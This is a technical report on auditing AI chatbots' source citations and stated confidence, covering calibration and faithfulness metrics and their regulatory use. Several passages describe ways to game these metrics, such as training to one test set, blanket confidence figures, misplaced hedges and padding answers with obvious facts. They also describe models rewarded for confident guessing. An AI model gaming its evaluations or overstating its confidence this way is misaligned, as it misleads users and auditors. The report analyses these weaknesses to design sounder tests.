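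The example is less striking than it sounds. The influence score runs from 0 to 1 and mostly measures how many words differ between the old and new answers. It averaged 0.97 across the ten passages, so even the cited article with "little influence" must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing almost any passage changed almost all the wording, which suggests that the text was unstable regardless of the source. The cut-off for counting a passage as influential is normally the median score, so the system is designed to rate about half the passages as influential.

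A model can cite different sources when given the same input again. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 rewrite 120 answers from identical inputs, whether it cited a particular page changed in 15% of cases. A tester who removes a page and runs the model once therefore cannot tell whether a difference is due to the missing page or to chance. Running each version five times would help, but testing an answer with ten passages would then take 55 runs.

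Removing a source can also fail to show that the model used it, because another page may contain the same fact. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, removing one passage at a time distinguished the two kinds of claim only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. ContextCite, which removed 64 random combinations of text per claim, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. If a tester removes every page that contains the fact and the model still makes the claim, this shows only that the model could have produced it from memory.

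### Looking inside the model

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can measure how much the passages change them for the disputed number. This was the best signal Abbas and colleagues found, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But claims from memory are rare, and at best 45% of the flags were correct. The signal also mainly detects whether the model had already learned a fact, and even then the model may have taken it from the passages.

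*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) read the model's attention weights, which record how strongly it draws on each part of its input while writing, then hid parts of the input and measured how much less probable the model's own answer became. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the document passages that received the most attention had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of cited passages. For audio clips, the ratio was 3.1. Of 120 answers that cited a time span in a clip, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

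In another case from the same comparison, the passages that MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited mattered more than those that OmniTrace picked out. Attention is therefore not a reliable way to judge every model's citations.

van Dort and Heuss trace the decision to cite through the internal components of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how this shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence. Researchers call this activation patching.

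Much of the decision to cite depended on whether the name in the question, Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. Making the components the researchers had identified 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed how many answers were correct.

These results suggest that citing may run alongside answering and depend partly on matching names. They do not show that the model ignored the document, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how it arrived at "Kampala". The study also covers only one small model, traced on short questions with a single document each.

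### Building the citation into the system

Developers can restrict what a system writes so that less depends on the model's own account of its sources. In one version of the system by Yeginbergen and colleagues, software allows the model to continue a quotation only with words that come next in the cited document, so every completed quotation matches the document word for word. But the model writes each claim before the quotation, so it can still search for support after making the claim. It can also quote the wrong passage, and with this restriction Qwen3-8B scored 17 out of 100 for quoting the right text on biomedical questions. A document's position also seemed to affect whether it was cited, as 82% of citations on those questions went to the first two of five documents.

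A system that selects a quotation first and then writes a sentence from it gives stronger assurance. If the model sees only the selected passage while it writes, no other retrieved page can contribute to that sentence, though the model's memory still can, as the Seljuk example shows.

Only a system that returns the exact passage, with no text of its own, guarantees that the answer came from the source. Such a system would suit a patient who wants the ibuprofen warning from an official leaflet. It would work much less well for a question that needs several sources, and the copying systems that Gao and colleagues tested scored badly on fluency or correctness.

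### What an outside auditor could run

| Method | Access needed | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Planting words or changing a fact | Control over the text the model reads | Yes, with the auditor's own documents |
| Removing a source | The same, plus many repeated runs | Yes, with the auditor's own documents |
| Comparing probabilities | The model's probabilities with and without the passages | Usually not |
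| Reading attention or tracing components | The model's internal values | No |
| Checking that the quotation came first | The system's design and logs | Only with the company's help |
| Checking that the answer is an exact passage | The answer and the source | Yes |

Selvam and Ghosh show that outsiders can run controlled tests on a closed model. They gave GPT-5.4 a search tool from another company, Exa, stored every result, and changed one thing at a time. But a test like this covers only the model, not the product people use, which has its own search system and instructions.

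To test the product, an auditor would need the company to store the search results behind a sample of real answers and rerun the system on edited copies of those results. A regulator could require this without asking for the model's weights. The auditor could then estimate how often the system's answers change to match the edited sources, but could not prove that the model used the leaflet in its answer to a particular patient.

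## Measuring confidence stated as a number

When a chatbot states its confidence as a percentage, a tester can check its calibration directly, though only over many answers.

### How the test works

The tester collects questions with known answers, has the model answer each one with a confidence from 0% to 100%, and marks the answers. The next step is to group the answers by confidence, usually in bands of ten percentage points, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

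ECE = Σ (*n*b / *n*) × |accuracy*b* − confidence*b*|,

where *n* is the number of answers and *n*b the number in group *b*. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. The gap is 10 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 5 points, or 0.05.

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

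Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*i − *y*i)².

The Brier score squares the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.25 if it states 90%, so exaggerating its confidence makes its expected score worse. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

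Calibration error depends on choices that a rule would have to specify, including the width of the confidence ranges used to group answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 71% confidence and gets 89 right, and gives another 100 at 79% and gets 61 right. In a single group from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the error is zero. With groups five points wide, the two sets are measured separately and the error is 18 points.

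Studies also differ in how they score a model's refusal to answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) leaves refusals out of the calibration error. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of 200 four-option questions, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, reasoning that leaving refusals out would benefit the models that refuse the hardest questions.

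Small samples also make well-calibrated models look miscalibrated. With 100 questions spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 10 points by chance alone. With 1,000 questions, it would show about 3 points. A rule that allowed an error of at most 5 points would therefore fail almost every model if it were tested on 100 questions.

### Two models that are right equally often

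A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping the reader judge whether a particular answer is right. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. The first states 70% confidence in every answer. The second states 100% confidence in its 70 right answers and 0% in its 30 wrong ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

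| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated | 70% on all 100 | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 |
| Right answers | 70 | 54 of the 60, 16 of the 40 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Model A's percentage is a blanket disclaimer. With model B, the patient could rely on the 90% answers and take the others to a pharmacist. AUROC shows the difference most plainly. Here it compares the confidence of right and wrong answers, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

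The Brier score reflects both properties. When all answers in a group have the same stated confidence, it equals

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + average squared calibration gap − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both models start from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and have no calibration gap. Model B's groups are 20 points above and 30 points below the overall accuracy, which takes off 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

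If a rule limited only calibration error, a developer could comply by measuring the system's accuracy on similar questions and printing that figure under every answer. The rule therefore also has to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Testing separation alone is not enough, because a model that put 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but be far too confident in its wrong answers.

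A limit on the Brier score, where lower is better, would cover both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but the score also improves with accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 with 82.7% of answers right, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105 with 70.5% right. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative, although the two Brier scores are almost equal. A regulator should ask for accuracy, calibration error and AUROC separately.

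### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects a tenth of a point from guessing, so guessing is always the better strategy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why confident errors persist, since developers tune their models to do well on these tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its marking guide an honest "I don't know" could still score below an answer with invented facts. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

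Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. At 75% it costs 3; the paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. A model that is 60% sure should answer at the 50% threshold, where it expects 0.2 points, and decline at 75%, where it expects to lose 0.6.

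National exams have penalized wrong answers for decades, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions must state the confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more readily scores better when the penalty is light, a cautious one scores better when it is heavy, and developers have no reason to agree on either approach. If the threshold is stated, the best policy is always to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds it.

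This lets an auditor test a model's confidence without requiring it to state a number. The auditor runs the same questions with thresholds of, say, 50%, 75% and 90%, and checks that at least that percentage of the answers given at each threshold are right. But a system that always declines would pass at every threshold, so the rule also needs to set a minimum number of correct answers.

### Training on confidence

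Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested what happens when training itself takes confidence into account. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other version had to state a confidence *q* as well, and the reward subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)².

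With a squared-error penalty, a model has no incentive to give obviously wrong answers at 0% confidence, even though they carry no penalty. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*², so a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, a deliberately wrong answer can do better. An answer with an even chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong one at 0% confidence would receive zero.

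The training questions required facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of cases, the researchers removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unrelated sets, including mathematics and trivia.

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
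| Similar to training | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Similar to training | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar to training | With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | With confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures for ordinary training are the same as those for a model that states 100% every time. Such a model's calibration error and Brier score both equal its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.50. Training with confidence nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

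On the six other sets, the error was still 0.21. A developer could therefore train a model to pass a calibration test on one kind of question, then sell the model for use on another. The study covers only one small model, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on the largest systems.

The Brier reward trains models to state confidence that matches their accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that mainly rewards a match between the stated number and the model's own confidence. The method keeps a smaller reward for matching accuracy, because improving one match can worsen the other. Large commercial models still have trouble stating their own confidence faithfully. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which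 Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Stated confidence in the models of 2026

Early chatbots stated high confidence almost regardless of what they were asked. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models gave an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, whether the explanations were good or bad.

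Some recent models still do something similar. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models folders of invented financial documents and asked each of 41 questions three times. The table shows results for two of the models when the folder held only the documents needed to answer the question.

| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | Right | Claude Fable 5: answers | Right |
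|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 123 | 82.9% | 97 | 94.8% |
| 80–89% | 0 | – | 20 | 65.0% |
| 60–79% | 0 | – | 5 | 80.0% |
| Below 60% | 0 | – | 1 | 100% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98.5% confidence on average, so its calibration error was about 16 points. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the figures imply an error of about 5 points. Sánchez then asked the same questions with the same documents placed in a folder full of irrelevant ones. This changed only how hard the evidence was to find, and the errors rose to about 19 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 points for Claude Fable 5.

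Part of this overconfidence came from grading errors. The grading software rejected "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million", which made confident correct answers look overconfident. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the cluttered folder had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%. The rows in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because the 123 answers cover only 41 questions and so are not independent.

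ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, which a model would get by picking one of the four options at random and stating 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, with 0.367. It would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time, so a reader would have done better to ignore its numbers.

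The best models were underconfident on the questions about unknowable facts. They usually gave 25% as their confidence, but their answers were right far more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. A developer would have to raise their confidence figures to improve calibration, which few people have in mind when they ask for AI systems to be more open about doubt.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model was well calibrated on mathematical proofs with missing steps. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average calibration errors, at 0.12 to 0.13. Claude Opus 4.5 did so despite getting only 41% right, though its worst confidence group was off by 0.22. At the highest confidence level, which matters most to someone deciding whether to skip a check, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008,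 compared with 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

### Knowing when not to answer

There is more evidence on abstention, where a model declines to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run by the company Artificial Analysis, of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, with no web search. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer deducts one, and declining scores zero. Overall scores range from −100 to 100. The one-point deduction corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose.

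Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions right. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. The lowest rate is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, which nearly always declined or gave a partial answer when they did not know.

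Both figures are correct, but they give readers very different impressions. About 13% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 attempted were wrong, while the 57% covers only questions where it lacked the right answer. A rule that capped the "hallucination rate" without defining it would encourage each company to choose the more flattering figure.

The ranking also depends on how bad a wrong answer is. A threshold of 90% means deducting 9 points for each error, which would lower Claude Fable 5.2's score from 67 to about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A Gemini 4 model with a 4% error rate would beat that if it got a tenth of the questions right. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the models about the nine-point penalty. Claude might decline more often if told, which is a reason to state the threshold. For a drug dose, a threshold of 90% seems more sensible than 50%.

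A cap on wrong answers alone would favour systems that know very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. On that version, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 and GPT-6 Astra had 44.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 57 on this test's public questions. The 14-point gap between the two published scores is larger than many differences between competitors. Fable 5.1 hands some blocked questions to weaker models, which may explain part of the gap, and the settings or the grading may explain more. The choice of public questions probably matters less, because 86 models scored almost the same on both public and private ones in the current version.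 A regulator would have to specify the product, the settings and the grader before treating any such score as evidence.

The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score barely changed, so it hides this difference when reported alone. A user who relies on the system for quick facts may prefer the newer model, but a hospital may prefer the older one because it gave fewer wrong answers.

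### What a regulator could prove

A single complaint can't prove bad calibration, and a handful is weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot states 90% confidence in each of 20 answers and gets four wrong. A perfectly calibrated system would do at least that badly about 13% of the time. For 20 wrong answers out of 100, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A regulator would therefore have to run its own test or compel the company to hand over a large, fair sample.

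A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on the test questions. Tao and colleagues asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to state its confidence on three sets of factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.56 on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately obscure questions, and about 0.31 on the other two. A company accused of overconfidence could fairly reply that its users ask easier questions. An average can also hide poor calibration on individual subjects. A system that is 10 points overconfident about medicines and 10 points underconfident about history could look perfectly calibrated on a mixed test. A rule for a pharmacy chatbot would therefore need a test that uses questions people ask pharmacists.

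Measured calibration also depends on how the confidence number is obtained. For GPT-5 Mini, Tao and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.32 on everyday search questions when the model stated its confidence, and 0.13 when they estimated confidence from the consistency of repeated answers. Most users see neither kind of estimate, because they never ask for a percentage. Good results on these numbers are therefore weak evidence about how well the words in an ordinary answer convey confidence, and the wording needs to be tested separately.

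Checking whether a model's stated confidence is accurate requires questions with known answers. The White House rule that models must acknowledge uncertainty where information is contradictory applies mainly to questions without known answers. For example, when trials of a treatment have conflicting results, a tester can't score a model's confidence that the treatment works until the conflict is resolved.

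Confidence is harder to measure for long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a biography with one or more falsehoods could count as an error, but admit that it would be more natural to consider how many it contains. If a report makes 50 independent statements and each has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. The system would therefore have to state 36% confidence in the whole report, even though about 49 of the 50 statements would be expected to be right. Stating confidence for each sentence, as in the training by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, would give the reader more information, but a tester would need to know whether every sentence was true to check it.

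## Measuring uncertainty expressed in words

A tester has to turn an expression such as "probably" or "I doubt" into a number before checking it. People read the same expression differently, so this step adds an error that stated percentages do not have.

### From a word to a number

The usual method is to ask people. In a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, more than 120 people said what probability they associated with each of 18 phrases, and several research teams now use the averages. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, give models a list of 17 phrases with these values. Nine of them are:

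| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 |
| Highly likely | 0.87 |
| We believe | 0.75 |
| Likely | 0.71 |
| Probably | 0.69 |
| About even | 0.51 |
| We doubt | 0.22 |
| Unlikely | 0.21 |
| Almost no chance | 0.07 |

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, with bands based on a review of earlier studies of words for uncertainty. On this scale, "likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, just short of the survey's 0.71, and "certain" covers everything above 0.90.

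An average also hides how much readings vary. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". If half of readers took it to mean 30% and half 70%, the average would be 50%, which nobody had in mind. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents a phrase as a distribution of readings instead of one number.

Tao and colleagues built the largest of these datasets, because 18 phrases cover little of what models write. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 200 questions at five levels of confidence, and took 10,000 of the resulting sentences. Five paid workers rated each sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers then used the ratings of the workers who had followed the instructions most carefully to set a normal range for each level, and discarded every rating outside it. This left only 12,762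 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the required three ratings.

Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as 100 for a refusal to answer. But a filter that removes three quarters of the ratings for being unusual must also remove some honest disagreement, so the dataset makes readers look more alike than they are. The researchers also trained a small model to score hedges. Its typical error on these sentences was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. Part of that difference may come from training on ratings that had passed the same filter.

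Most other studies have a judge model score the wording. In *MetaFaith*, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the survey averages on 300 short answers. An earlier team's instructions produced a correlation of only 0.21 in the same test. Eikema and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5's scores and their own labels, but they had trained the model that wrote those answers to use a table of nine hedges, which are easier to score than free wording.

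### Two targets for one hedge

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about when obscure drugs were approved. For each drug, it gives the same date in 14 of 20 attempts, and 30 of the 100 dates are right. If it writes "likely" every time, the word (0.71 in the survey) closely matches the model's confidence (0.70) but overstates its accuracy (0.30) by about 40 points. "Probably not" (0.25 in the survey) would be close to the model's accuracy but far from its confidence.

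Tao and colleagues tested how well models' hedges matched their accuracy. On deliberately obscure questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. The same instruction barely affected GPT-5, whose error stayed at 0.47 and whose AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.53, close to guessing. A rule requiring developers to add such an instruction would therefore affect different models very differently.

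The evidence that making confidence match accuracy makes hedging match confidence less well is weaker than it looks. In *MetaFaith*, two methods designed to make confidence match accuracy cut the score for faithful hedging from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Both methods produce a new estimate of the model's confidence, so the score may have dropped because the hedges were compared with a different estimate, not because the hedging got worse. A third method, which rescales confidence, raised the score in 8 of 16 comparisons.

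### Scoring faithful hedging

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised the score that most later studies use. It takes four steps:

1. A judge model splits the answer into separate statements.
2. It gives each statement a *decisiveness* from 0 to 1, meaning the probability that a reader would assign to the statement from its wording alone.
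3. The tester asks the model the same question 20 more times. The model's confidence in a statement is the share of these answers that do not contradict it.
4. The score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |decisiveness*i* − confidence*i*|,

where *n* is the number of statements. Take the patient's answer, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. It probably also makes lisinopril less effective." If all 20 new answers agree with the opening statement and 12 agree with the other, the gaps are 0 and 0.09, and the answer scores 0.96. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.40 and the score 0.80.

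Unlike calibration, this score applies to a single answer, so a regulator could investigate one complaint. But with 20 repetitions, a measured confidence of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 21 points, and narrowing that to 5 points would take about 370 repetitions. The test can show that a flat assertion was unjustified when eight of 20 answers contradict it, but not that the model should have written "likely" instead of "about even".

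A plain average over many answers would overrate a model that never hedges. If the model's average confidence were 0.8, it would score 0.8 without expressing any doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of confidence and weight each band equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 if its confidence covers the whole range.

### Why hedging everything scores well

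Yona and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is too low for some uninformative models. A model that writes "about even" in every answer always has a decisiveness of about 0.5. The gap between its decisiveness and its confidence is 0.45 in the highest and lowest confidence bands and 0.05 in the two middle ones. The average gap across all bands is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75. A model that chose its level of decisiveness at random for each answer would score about 0.67.

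A newer version of the score may reward constant hedging even more. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning. Many models' confidence stays within a narrow range, which leaves some of the ten bands almost empty, so the paper averages only over the range each model uses. If that range were 0.5 to 1, a model that wrote "we believe" before every statement would score about 0.88.

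Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, acknowledge that uniform hedging gives the reader no information about a particular answer. They propose matching each hedge to the model's confidence in that answer, but requiring a minimum score for this match, say 0.7, would not enforce it. A rule would also have to require that answers become more decisive as the model's confidence rises, which a constant hedge cannot satisfy.

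### What prompting and training achieve

Yona and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google in 2024. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and all scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When they were told to hedge if unsure, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. The hedges were poorly placed, because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge others that kept changing.

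*MetaFaith* extended this to 16 models and ten sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without special instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple ones. The researchers then told each model that it was highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave it the list of phrases and values. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on a set of obscure trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.75. A model that said "about even" in every answer would also score 0.75.

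The list alone, without any mention of self-awareness, produced 52% to 78% of the gain, depending on the model. The judge's instructions also contain sample ratings that nearly match the survey, such as 0.129 for "little chance", so the models received much the same scale that the judge used to mark them. Giving models this scale is a sensible way to get them to use words as people do, but the resulting gain is weak evidence that they became better at recognising their own doubt.

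Three graduate students who compared 120 pairs of response sets preferred the *MetaFaith* versions to simple hedging 83% of the time. They work with language models, so other readers might choose differently.

Eikema and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They sampled ten answers to each of about 5,700 trivia questions, measured how much the answers agreed, added the matching hedge from their table, and trained the model on the result. When the hedge was part of the sentence, scores on similar questions rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 for three small open models. Scores also rose on two other sets of factual questions, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

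Some of the resulting answers are faithful but odd. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This is faithful because the model seldom gives that name, but "I don't know" would probably be more useful to someone looking for the director.

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reported higher scores from their reinforcement learning method. It rewards a model when the confidence number after each sentence matches the consistency of its answers, and rewards it more if it also correctly predicted how well its numbers would match. Another model then replaces the numbers with hedges. The table gives averages over ten sets of questions, using the newer version of the score.

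| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Training by Eikema and colleagues | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, then hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The original Llama scores match those in *MetaFaith* on all ten sets. *MetaFaith* used the older formula, so the rise from 0.60 may mix two measures. The comparison between methods is more useful. The earlier training lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 percentage points here, a far larger drop than Eikema and colleagues saw on their own models. With the *MetaFaith* prompt, the much larger GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

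A breakdown by confidence gives better evidence that the reinforcement-learning result isn't constant hedging. The trained models' numbers followed their confidence at every level, while models trained by the earlier method did poorly at low confidence. Training Qwen3-8B to predict its own performance also seems to have helped a great deal, since the same training without that prediction scored only 0.51 for the stated numbers.

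### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

A model could use "perhaps" differently from most people but still consistently, so someone who knew the model's habits could learn to interpret the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by the consistency of repeated answers.

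A model's average confidence when it used a given hedge shifted between tasks. When the researchers used a hedge's average from one set of questions to predict the model's confidence on new questions from the same set, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, it was 0.12 to 0.29. Different hedges also had similar averages. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, so a model often had about the same confidence when it said "possibly" as when it said "very likely".

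Models tended to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but mainly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between tasks was 0.86 with that option and 0.39 without it. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For one small Qwen model, it did not fall. For most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but little from which hedge it is. A rule requiring several grades of doubt would therefore depend on a distinction that the wording rarely conveys.

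Prompts in the style of *MetaFaith* made this worse. In all four models that Liu and Cohan tried, the average confidence levels of different hedges moved closer together, and for Llama-3.1-8B the relative spread fell from 29% to 13%. The prompts changed which words the models used but did not make different words stand for different levels of confidence.

Models may have difficulty recognising doubt or choosing words for it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested only the choice of words, by giving nine models the numbers. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood in a region. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. The researchers scored whether stronger phrases went with higher values, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused.

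For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and the next best model scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same input, and its choices were within about 8 points of expert scales on average. At least one leading model can therefore turn a known probability into a suitable word, which suggests that poor hedging in such a model comes more from inaccurate estimates of its own confidence than from word choice.

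For uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most models chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of the figures. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet put this kind of uncertainty into words, but the test may have been too demanding. The standard deviation of the estimates was only about 7 percentage points even in the most uncertain forecasts, and less than 2 in the least uncertain. A careful person who saw one forecast at a time might never choose "completely uncertain" either. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

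### Hedges in the wrong place

A developer who must show that answers "express uncertainty" can put the hedges where they do no commercial harm:

> Lisinopril is probably a blood pressure drug. Ibuprofen makes it less effective.

This answer has as many hedges as the patient's original one, so a rule that counted hedges would treat them alike, but the faithfulness score detects the misplaced hedge. If the model is fully confident of the first statement and 60% confident of the second, the answer scores 0.64.

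Padding an answer with obvious facts can hide the same fault. A statement made without a hedge but held with 60% confidence scores 0.60 on its own. If the developer adds four facts that the model always gets right and states plainly, the average gap falls from 0.40 to 0.08 and the answer scores 0.92. The patient still reads the doubtful statement as certain. Scoring only the statements that answer the question would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which those are.

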